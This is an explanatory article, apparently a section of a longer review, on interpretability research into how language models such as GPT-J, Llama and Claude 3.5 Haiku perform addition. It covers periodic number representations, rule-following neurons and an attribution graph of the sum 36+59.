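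In GPT-J, MLP layers do most of the computing, which is in some tension with the filtering results for GPT-2-XL, where the remainders came mainly from attention layers. This may be because the models differ, or more simply because attention layers can pass on results computed elsewhere. Five of the important heads in GPT-J take the finished sum from earlier MLP layers and pass it on to the output. A filter on attention would remove a remainder passed on by such heads, wherever the model had computed it.

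GPT-J's mistakes suggest that it goes wrong when reading the answer from the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Lost carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because those answers did not come mostly from sums whose last digits add up to at least 10. The model's final scores have a strong period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also receive high scores.

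### Errors that are close in digits

Levy and Geva (2025) propose in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each decimal digit separately. They started from errors in longer sums. For 132+238+324+139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, even though the last two are closer in value. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one.

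They then trained probes, which are simple models that predict a property from activations, to read numbers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes placed each digit on a circle with ten positions, and they recovered all digits of unseen numbers 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Accuracy was about 70 per cent in base 5 and usually below 20 per cent in other bases. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

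Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by giving it problems such as 375+0 and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, but came close in about half. A similar change along a straight line produced the exact number less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles evidently matter, but the model must also have other sources for the same digits, which Levy and Geva do not rule out.

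Their account matches the wave account on the last digit, because a circle for the last digit is a wave with period 10. The two accounts differ on the tens. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 share a position and 40 is a full step away, whereas on a circle with period 100, 39 is right next to 40. The circle with period 100 can therefore replace a separate carry, which the tens digit alone cannot do.

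The errors alone are weaker evidence for the digit account than they seem. A correct last digit combined with a poor estimate also gives 823 instead of 833, and an error of 10 changes only one digit unless the tens digit passes between 9 and 0. Errors of exactly 100 are harder to explain this way, because an estimate that far off should produce errors of 90 and 110 nearly as often. The digit account also better explains Llama's results when Levy and Geva asked it which of two numbers is larger. It was right 92 per cent of the time when only the hundreds digits differed and 94 per cent when only the last digits did. If it had compared overall sizes, it should have done much better on the hundreds.

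The idea that models represent digits separately, however, does not predict the near misses that remained when Zhou and colleagues filtered out the short periods. The failure to read off a number's exact value is also not evidence against a rough estimate, which needs much less precision.

### When a wave contains a usable remainder

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a strong wave in a model's number embeddings does not mean that the model can use the remainder. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. Probes that read the last digit from the embeddings scored 85 for the transformer and near 0 for the LSTM, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM scored lower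 even though its period-10 wave was stronger.

This is because the strength of the waves depends on how far apart the average vectors of the ten groups (numbers ending in 0, numbers ending in 1, and so on) lie, not on how widely the numbers scatter within each group. Suppose an embedding places a number with last digit r and m complete tens at the point Ar + Bm on a line. A sets the strength of the waves. If B is large and of the wrong size, the groups interleave, and no simple boundary separates them.

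Fu and colleagues, who include everyone who worked on the GPT-2-XL study, count it among the studies whose conclusions went beyond what such patterns support. This objection doesn't apply to the study's filtering experiment, because it changed the waves and measured the effect on the answers.

The contrast between pretrained and untrained networks also needs qualifying. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition from scratch in two settings. When every operand and sum was a single token, the embeddings contained no reliable remainders and varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. This matches the GPT-2-XL network trained from scratch. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, the probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. Each group in the answer is

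(first group + second group + carry) mod 1000,

so the task itself requires remainders. Pretraining on text is therefore one way to acquire them, and addition with suitable tokens is another.

### How much of the computation the waves explain

There is now stronger evidence that Llama uses such waves. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the same probes to alter activations in questions about hours, months and weekdays, and the answers changed accordingly. Months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7, yet the model represented the intermediate sums with the decimal periods. Probes that had only picked up a coincidence in the addition problems would be unlikely to change the answers in these other tasks.

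The exact shape is less certain. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They compared several shapes for quantities such as the operands, the sum, single digits and carries. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, the product of two circles. They regard this as a refinement of the helix. The plain helix in their comparison had only one period.

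Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a quantity's shape is its own or comes from related quantities. They removed the directions that represent the related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger or weaker. The evidence became weaker in 81 per cent of 1,330 cases across addition and multiplication, and they call these shapes inherited. The digits of the answer and the carries never had a shape of their own. A circle for the last digit of a sum may therefore reflect the digits from which the model computes it. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others did.

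For addition, removing the directions of one shape lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. The small drop in Llama fits its weaker result in the earlier helix study. It may also mean that Llama holds the same information in several places, since Kumar and colleagues removed at most five directions at a time.

Other models seem to rely on the waves much less. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that writes numbers digit by digit, for the directions that control its answers to sums and differences below 100. They found 22 directions whose contents, when swapped between two problems, usually replaced one answer with another. The 11 directions most similar to waves produced only 23 per cent of this effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

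Thirteen of the 22 directions in Gemma have almost no influence on the digit the model is about to write, but they still contain the number. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping these directions left that digit unchanged and made the second digit match the other answer in 77.6 per cent of cases. So Gemma has already computed the second digit when it writes the first. Juan and colleagues do not establish how it does this, and the wave account explains only a small part of it.

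### Better remainders, but not longer sums

If a model lacks a readable last digit, training it to represent one might help it add longer numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tried this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on operands of up to 15 digits. After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe at the answer position recovered the sum's last digit only 12.7 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Adding wave-based number embeddings and extra training targets, such as digit positions and carries, raised this to 84.8 per cent.

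The improvement did not carry over to much longer numbers:

| Length of operands | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra number training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 digits | 94.44% | 97.69% |
| 16 or 17 digits | 0.10% | 26.65% |
| 18 or 19 digits | 0.00% | 0.10% |

A poor probe result does not show that the model cannot work out the last digit. The ordinary model got most sums within its training range right, even though the probe could hardly read that digit. The information may have been present in a form that a simple probe misses, or the model may have computed it later.

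Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information is not enough for a model to extend addition reliably. This is unsurprising, because even with an exact last digit, an estimate of an 18-digit sum would have to be correct to within 4. To add such numbers, a model has to line up their parts and pass carries between them, and a good representation of remainders doesn't do either of these things.

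## Neurons that follow simple rules

The wave and helix accounts describe patterns across many neurons at once. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons one by one. They found that many of the neurons that matter for arithmetic follow a simple rule, such as responding when the result is between 150 and 180. Each sum satisfies only some of these rules, so the set of neurons involved varies from sum to sum. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" (rules of thumb) and conclude that language models do arithmetic neither with a robust algorithm nor by recalling memorised answers.

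### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

Their main model was Llama3-8B, with no extra training in arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, all of which the model answers correctly. The operands and the result each had to fit in a single token.

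Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using its activation from a prompt with a different answer. They measured the effect as

E = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where r is the answer to the original prompt, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after patching. E is large if patching makes r′ more likely or r less likely.

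Very few attention heads had a large effect. For addition, six heads together with all the MLP layers reached a faithfulness of 0.97, and the average over the four operations was 0.96. Three of the six bring the operands and the operator to the last position. The first MLP layer also matters because its neurons add information about each number, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8.

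Probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position and only from layer 16 on, so Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons in the MLP layers from that layer to the last. In each of these 16 layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) were enough for high faithfulness when the other neurons stayed at their average activation. The important neurons differ between operations. On average, two operations share 54 per cent of the neurons important to either.

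### What counts as a rule

Each neuron in an MLP layer has an activation, which depends on the input, and an output vector, which is always the same. The layer writes

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

into the running vector, where h is a neuron's activation and v its output vector. An operand plot, a grid with one cell for every pair of operands, shows when a neuron is active. The logit lens, applied to v, shows which numbers the neuron favours as answers.

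Nikankin and colleagues looked through such plots and sorted the patterns into types. For 36+59, the main types would apply like this:

| Type of rule | A rule that 36+59 satisfies | Does 36+52 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operand in a range | First operand is between 0 and 50 | Yes |
| Operand with a given remainder | Second operand leaves 4 when divided by 5 | No |
| Result in a range | Result is between 90 and 120 | No |
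| Result with a given remainder | Result leaves 0 when divided by 5 | No |
| Digit pattern | Result ends in 5 | No |

Digit patterns can also involve an operand or another digit, such as a 6 in the tens place. There are two rarer types of rule: one applies when the operands are equal, and the other, found only in division, applies when the result is one of a few unrelated numbers.

Some of these rules are direct, meaning that the activation depends on both operands and the output vector raises the scores of results that fit the rule. For example, one neuron in layer 31 responds to sums from about 240 to 270, and the ten numbers whose scores it raises most are 250 to 259. Other rules are indirect, meaning that the activation depends on a single operand, and the output vector often carries information for later layers instead of raising the answer's score. A neuron in layer 16 responds when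 the operands are small, but the numbers whose scores it raises most include 922, 169 and 322.

The range rules amount to a magnitude path, which estimates how large the sum is. The last-digit path consists of the rules for remainders after division by 2 or 5 and the patterns for the last digit. Both kinds of rule are common. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same scheme to the addition neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for equations, code and word problems alike. They assigned 387 labels for result ranges and 596 for result remainders.

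But some rules don't fit the division into two paths. A remainder after division by 3 or 7 gives neither the size nor the last digit, and a rule for the tens digit alone fits better with the idea that the model handles each digit separately.

### How weak rules can select one number

No single rule determines the answer. Each active neuron raises the scores of many numbers a little, and the correct one should collect the most support. Suppose that only four direct rules apply to 36+59 and that each adds one point to every number that fits:

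| Rule | 85 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 70 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 80 and 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 90 and 120 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each range alone contains three numbers that end in 5, but only 95 lies in all three ranges. Overlapping ranges can therefore give a much finer estimate than any single range. As with the waves in GPT-2-XL, adding up the scores selects the nearest number with the right last digit.

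The rules in this example do not explain how the model computes the sum's size and last digit. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 needs input that distinguishes the operand pairs that give such results from other pairs, and its operand plot does not show how earlier layers produce that input.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues automated the sorting. To test whether a neuron follows a given rule, their procedure goes through these steps:

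1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands up to 300.
2. If the rule is direct, multiply each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer for that pair.
3. Count the pairs that satisfy the rule and call this number k.
4. Take the k pairs with the highest values and find the proportion of them that satisfy the rule.

If the proportion is at least 0.6, the neuron counts as following the rule. A neuron can follow several rules at once. By this criterion, 91 per cent of the top neurons follow at least one rule.

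The threshold is harder to meet for a narrow rule than for a broad one. About a tenth of all pairs have a sum that ends in 5, so a neuron unrelated to the last digit would score only about 0.1 on that rule. If the rule is that the first operand lies between 0 and 100, an unrelated neuron would score about a third. A neuron can receive a label even if up to 40 per cent of the pairs with the highest values break the rule.

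There is no independent record of what each neuron does. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by manually estimating how many labels were wrong or missing, and they acknowledge that people, not the model, defined the categories. The ranges also come in fixed steps, so a neuron that responds from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

The number of neurons that receive a label depends heavily on which rules are allowed. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) selected the 320 neurons with the largest effect on addition in Llama3-8B. They allowed only rules about one digit of the result, such as "ends in 6", and only 66 of the neurons received a label at the same threshold of 0.6. Yet switching off all 320 reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while switching off 320 random neurons had no effect. A neuron can evidently be important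 without meeting the threshold for any of these digit rules.

### Predicting the relevant neurons from the operands

Labeling a neuron by when it is active does not show that the model uses it that way, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons labeled with a particular rule, such as an even first operand. They then compared 100 problems to which the rule applies with 100 to which it does not, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. For addition, mean accuracy across the rules fell to about 0.56 on the problems to which the rule applied and about 0.86 on the others. Because the same neurons were switched off for both groups, general damage to the model cannot explain the gap. The drop to 0.86 suggests that many of these neurons also contribute to sums outside their rule, as expected if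 they follow several rules.

Even where the rule applied, the model got more than half of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons stay inactive on some of the problems their rule covers, so the model was not relying on them there. Each problem also satisfies many other rules, whose neurons continue to support the correct answer.

In the second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues took a single problem, used its operands and correct result to work out which rules apply, and switched off the neurons that best match those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons whose labels do not apply. Switching off the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more, in models with six to 70 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

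This is the most direct evidence that different sums depend on different neurons, and that the operands indicate which ones. It doesn't quite test predictions about unseen sums, because the labels came from the neurons' responses to all pairs of operands, including those in the test. But a last-digit label is based on about 9,000 pairs, so any single pair has very little influence on it.

The experiment also implies that sums share neurons to the extent that they satisfy the same rules. The sums 36+59 and 36+52 have the same first operand, so they should share the neurons that respond to it. Their results end in different digits, 5 and 8, so they should differ in most of the neurons that respond to the last digit of the result.

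### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B correctly answers 97 per cent of additions with operands up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for its arithmetic errors. A problem might satisfy too few rules, or the neurons for the rules it does satisfy might support the correct answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it did not.

The unsolved problems had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, Nikankin and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the score that its output vector gives to the correct answer, then added up the results. The total was lower for the unsolved problems. In the example above, if the neuron for results between 70 and 100 stays inactive, 95 and 105 tie at three points each, even though the sum still satisfies four rules.

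The difference in total support was slight, and the sample was small. The comparison also leaves out the support for the wrong answer, which must have been higher for the model to choose it. Du and colleagues provide more direct evidence that stronger support would help. In 388 cases where the model's answer was wrong, they suppressed the neurons for one value of the last digit and set those for the correct value to their usual activation. This corrected 213 of the answers. The method requires knowing the correct digit in advance, so it helps explain the errors but can't be used to avoid them.

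### Whether the rules amount to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues use "robust algorithm" to mean a general method such as column addition. They point out that the rules form an unordered collection and that the model still makes mistakes. On their project page, they also argue from Pythia-6.9B's training that a separate algorithm is unlikely. They examined saved versions of the model from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The neurons built up gradually, and removing the 25 matching neurons in each layer made accuracy collapse at every stage. This is good evidence against a second mechanism that bypasses these neurons, but an algorithm could also work through them.

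*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* similarly concludes that models learn a series of increasingly complex shortcuts for multiplication rather than the method itself. Models learn the first and last digits of long products quickly but struggle with the middle ones, and the simplest available shortcuts also work better for the first and last digits.

In a broad sense, though, the bag of rules is an algorithm. Checking which rules apply, adding up their support for each number and choosing the number with the most support is a definite procedure, and with suitable ranges and remainders it always gives the correct sum. Occasional errors don't rule out an algorithm, because a network can carry out a sound method imprecisely. It is more useful to ask whether the rules are unrelated or follow from a shorter description.

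Kantamneni and Tegmark offer such a description for largely the same models. Their wave formulas for the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons include terms of the form

cos(2π(a + b − d) / T).

With T = 10, this term peaks whenever a+b has the same last digit as d, so a neuron that mainly follows it would look like it follows a last-digit rule. One circle with ten positions could therefore produce all ten last-digit rules. With T = 100, the term has a broad peak around d, much like a range rule. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism, and the formulas did leave some of GPT-J's performance unexplained.

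A result from Du and colleagues favours the circle, at least for the last digit. They trained a classifier to rank neurons by their importance for each digit of the result. Then they tried to change the answer's last digit by setting the top 50 neurons for the old digit to zero and the top 50 for the new digit to their average for that digit. This worked in 81.4 per cent of cases, but the rate depended on how far apart the digits are on a circle, where 9 is next to 0 and 5 is opposite it. Changing a 9 into a 0 worked 99.4 per cent of the time, and changing a 0 into a 5 only 37.4 per cent. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the neurons followed ten unrelated rules.

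*Modular Arithmetic* proposes a different common structure, in which the rules are fragments of separate circuits for each digit. The researchers examined the top neurons in each circuit in Llama 3 8B. A neuron that responds to even results belonged to the circuit for the last digit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the circuit for the hundreds digit. They describe the analysis as small and preliminary, and conclude that simple rules and structured computation can coexist. Some rules fit this scheme poorly. For example, the neuron that favours results from 250 to 259 depends on both the hundreds digit and the tens digit.

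The ablations show that these neurons matter, and for which sums, but not that the rules are independent of each other. They also cannot show whether the model has a method that works for numbers of any length, because every operand and result was a single token. Column addition requires access to the separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that receive numbers digit by digit might add differently.

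## The attribution graph of 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nikankin and colleagues found the rules that individual neurons follow, but not how one rule feeds into another. Five months later, in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced such connections for one sum, 36+59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method and main experiments, and Lindsey and colleagues examine the same features in other kinds of text.

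### From a language model to a graph

The trace starts with a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the network. Ameisen and colleagues keep the model's attention layers and replace the neurons in its MLP layers with features. Each feature takes the running vector at one layer as input and stays at zero unless that input passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The researchers train all the features together to reproduce the original MLP layers' outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

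The features only roughly approximate the original MLP outputs. For Claude, the normalised error is 21.7 per cent, and errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the error was only about 11.5 per cent, but the replacement model's top prediction still matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts, which left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

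Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt, with two corrections. They record how strongly each attention head reads from each position when the original model processes the prompt, and hold these values fixed. They also add, at every token and layer, the difference between the original MLP layer's output and the features' output. These added differences guarantee that this version gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

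Holding attention fixed makes the effect of one feature on another proportional to the first feature's activation. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge(s → t) = activation(s) · w(s → t),

where w adds up all the routes from s to t that do not pass through another feature. The sum of all edges into t is the input that t compares with its threshold.

An attribution graph consists of these edges and four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the most likely answers, and error nodes. An error node stands for one of the added differences. It influences other nodes, but the graph does not show what produces it. The graph shows what an attention head carries between positions, but not why the head reads from one position rather than another.

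Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so

B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer, which typically removes nine nodes in ten.

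A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers label the features by hand and group those that play the same role on the prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method found all the groups they needed. The published diagram of 36+59 is therefore a hand-made summary of a pruned graph, which describes an approximation of Claude. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including this one.

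### Reading an operand plot

Labels based on examples of text can easily be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums that end in 5, because the numbers that followed it in the examples ended in 5. With addition they could check every case. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with operands from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. (The prefix "calc:" helps the 18-layer model, but Claude does not need it.)

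For sums in this range, the resulting operand plot, with one operand on each axis, describes the feature's behaviour completely. The shape of the pattern shows what the feature depends on:

| Pattern in the plot | What the feature depends on | Example active on 36+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | One operand | Second operand ends in 9 |
| Regular grid of points | The last digits of both operands | 6+9 |
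| A blurred spot | The rough size of both operands | About 36 plus about 60 |
| Parallel diagonal lines | The last digit of the sum | Sum ends in 5 |
| A broad diagonal band | The rough size of the sum | Sum is about 92 |

Sums appear as diagonals because raising one operand by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the total unchanged. A feature for sums ending in 5 is active along the lines where the total is 5, 15, 25 and so on. The 6+9 feature is active only at isolated points on some of these lines, such as 16+9 and 36+59, and not at 38+57, although that sum also ends in 5. The researchers had missed this difference when they labelled the feature from text.

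A second plot shows which answers a feature promotes directly, and a third shows which number tokens activate a feature on an operand. Ameisen and colleagues used the three plots to sort features by how precise they are. Some features respond to an exact last digit, and others to a range from 2 to 50 wide. Many patterns repeat every 10 or every 100, and a few every 2, 5, 25 or 50. Other features respond to written patterns, such as numbers that start with 51, but these have little influence on the answers.

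### From 36 and 59 to 95

At the token for each operand, the graph has features for the number itself, its last digit and its rough size. For 36 these include "ends in 6" and "about 30", and for 59 they include "ends in 9" and "about 59". Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation takes place. There the graph continues in four steps:

1. "Add" features represent a property of one operand, such as "add a number ending in 9" or "add about 57".
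2. Lookup features respond to a combination of properties. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Others respond to "about 36 plus about 60" and "about 40 plus about 50".
3. Sum features represent properties of the result, namely "ends in 5" and "about 92".
4. These two properties together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer 95.

The feature in the last step ignores the hundreds, so it would also respond to a total of 195. Earlier features also promote suitable answers directly. For example, the 6+9 lookup raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the very last layers.

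Ameisen and colleagues describe three paths through this graph. One is for the last digit, and the other two estimate the size of the sum, one with moderate precision and one with low precision. Anthropic's summary for general readers mentions only two paths, one for a rough approximation and one for the exact last digit. The difference is partly in labelling. Lindsey and colleagues also contrast the last-digit path with a single low-precision path, where they put the lookup "about 36 plus about 60". Ameisen and colleagues call the same lookup medium-precision.

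But the finer estimate may matter. Taken literally, "about 40 plus about 50" gives 90, which is equally far from 85 and 95, so a last digit of 5 would not settle the answer. "About 36 plus about 60" gives 96, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. This arithmetic only illustrates how a second estimate could help. Because the labels are rough centres of blurred regions, it doesn't show how Claude weighs the two estimates.

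The diagram omits much of the full graph. Many of the omitted features only detect that the prompt involves numbers, and others make the model more likely to output a number of any kind. Both kinds are necessary, but they do not help to choose between 85 and 95.

Most of the rest of the graph agrees with what Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons. Their rules about operands correspond to the "add" features, and their rules about results correspond to the sum features. The graph also shows the lookup features in the middle and how the features connect, so Ameisen and colleagues call it a "Graph of Heuristics" instead of a bag of heuristics.

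### Why one step cannot detect a sum

The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If it reads the two operands directly, its total has the form

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b),

where u(a) is the contribution of the first operand and v(b) that of the second. Suppose such a feature is meant to detect a sum of 5. It should be active for 1+4 and 2+3. But

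h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It also applies to last digits. A one-step feature that responds to 36+59 and 38+57, which both end in 5, must also respond to 36+57, which ends in 3, or 38+59, which ends in 7.

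A lookup feature avoids the problem because it only has to detect one pair of digits. Let u be 1 if the first operand ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, let v be 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and set the threshold at 1.5. The sum u + v is 2 when both conditions hold and at most 1 otherwise, so the feature responds only to 6+9. Detecting "ends in 5" then takes a second step, in which a later feature can combine the outputs of 6+9, 7+8, 1+4 and the other pairs that give a 5.

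The constraint also limits lookup features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the 6+9 feature as responding to the two digits in either order. If a feature read the operands directly and responded to both 6+9 and 9+6, it would also respond to 6+6 or 9+9. To respond only to 6+9 and 9+6, it would need input from an earlier feature that already depends on both operands.

The argument shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that Claude stores a table of digit pairs. It also depends on each operand's contribution being independent of the other operand, which may not hold exactly if attention changes from sum to sum.

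Training the replacement model may favour lookup tables. In August 2025, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a joint review of work on attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn there that such training can "shatter" a geometric structure, because it rewards features for preserving information but not shape. Their example is addition, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers represented on a helix, while attribution graphs of the same task contain lookup features for particular combinations of operands.

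The two descriptions could therefore refer to one mechanism. If Claude represents last digits on a circle, a replacement model that can use only a few features at a time could cover the circle with separate features for 6+9, 7+8 and so on. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. They accept that some of their less important features may be artefacts of repeating patterns in the number representations, but they also found important features that waves cannot describe, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 95.

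### Suppressing parts of the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions in Claude itself. They set the activation of one group of features at a time to the negative of its original value (a label on the plotted results gives minus two times that value), then recorded the activations of the other groups and Claude's answer. Setting features to zero is often too weak to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

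| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| 36 "ends in 6" | Answer becomes 98 |
| 59 "ends in 9" | Answer becomes 91 |
| The 6+9 lookup | Support spreads over a range of about 5 numbers |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Support spreads over a wider range |
| 36 "about 30" or 59 "about 59" | Size lookups and size of the sum weaken; last-digit path stays intact |

The first two interventions weakened the whole last-digit path, including the 6+9 lookup and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The size path, including the "about 92" features, stayed mostly intact. Together with the last row of the table, this is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate in this sum.

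The exact answers are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues note that 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as though the remaining 9 had been added to itself, while the size path kept the answer in the nineties. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6+6 = 12 and give 92, but the answer was 91. The researchers advise taking such "numerology" with a grain of salt. The graph does not show why the model would use one operand's digit in place of the other's, and a random last digit would match the prediction one time in ten.

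The answer of 98 also does not settle how Claude combines size and last digit. Column addition with an altered last digit would give 98, but so would choosing the number ending in 8 that is nearest to an estimate of 94 or more, and the label "about 92" is too vague to rule out such an estimate. Both wrong answers are within 4 of the true sum, as one would expect if the last digit was disturbed but the estimate of size was not.

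Suppressing the 6+9 lookup, a source of the last digit, spread Claude's predictions over about five neighbouring numbers. This gives a rough idea of how precise the size estimate is, and it is evidently precise enough for the last digit to pick out a single answer. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2-XL, where every error was smaller than 6 after they removed the short waves from the attention layers.

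There is less evidence for the opposite case, in which the size path fails and the last-digit path still works. Claude should then give wrong answers that end in 5, such as 85 or 105. Ameisen and colleagues plot answers only for interventions on last-digit features or on "sum ends in 95". For the size features, they describe the effect on other features. Suppressing "sum ends in 95" does not supply the missing evidence. One might expect answers ending in 5 to remain favoured, because the "ends in 5" features come earlier in the graph, but support spread across a band of answers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this band may come from the "about 92" features.

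Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also built into the method. If one feature has a direct edge to another, suppressing the first almost automatically weakens the second, because the experiment keeps attention fixed just as the graph does. Effects that continue along longer paths and reach the answer are stronger evidence, and the last-digit path shows them. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

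More generally, Ameisen and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects between features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked all effects correctly. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

### Connections across all two-digit sums

An edge in an attribution graph belongs to one prompt, because it depends on how active the source feature is there. Behind it lies a quantity that does not change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it for each pair of features as

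V(s, t) = (d₁ + d₂ + …) · e,

where the vectors d are what the source writes at each layer before the target reads, and e is the direction in which the target reads. V is large if the source writes what the target looks for. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the part of the edge that runs directly through the running vector. Routes through attention are not included.

With millions of features, many pairs have a large V by accident although they are never active together. Such a connection has no effect on anything the model does. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by considering only features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. Most of the remaining connections make sense. Around the features active on 36+59, they found the following:

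- The 6+9 lookup feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35, 55 and 65 as well as 95.
- "Add a number ending in 9" feeds other lookups, such as 0+9 and 9+9.
- "Sum ends in 5" receives input from other lookups, such as 4+1 and 8+7.
- "About 36 plus about 60" receives input from "add about 62" as well as from "add about 57".

These connections suggest how parts of one trace could be used in other sums. For 16+9, the same 6+9 lookup would give the final 5, and different size features would help activate the feature for sums ending in 25. For 36+52, Claude would need a lookup for 6+2 and a feature for sums ending in 8.

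This is the broadest evidence in the two papers that the pathways traced for 36+59 are part of a general mechanism, since it draws on features from the whole range of two-digit sums. It is less direct than the interventions because the connections belong to the replacement model, and a suitable connection there does not prove that Claude uses it in a given sum.

The 18-layer model has similar families of features. Ameisen and colleagues provide an interactive map of the connections between all 2,931 features prominent in its two-digit addition. These features are less precise than Claude's, and the model gets 98.6 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, compared with 100 per cent for Claude. The lower precision may explain the lower accuracy, though the researchers did not test this.

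### The same lookup in journal citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6+9 lookup feature is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, the earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that one starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a table of business costs that rise by about $9,000 a row, the feature is active where $35,820 follows $26,880.

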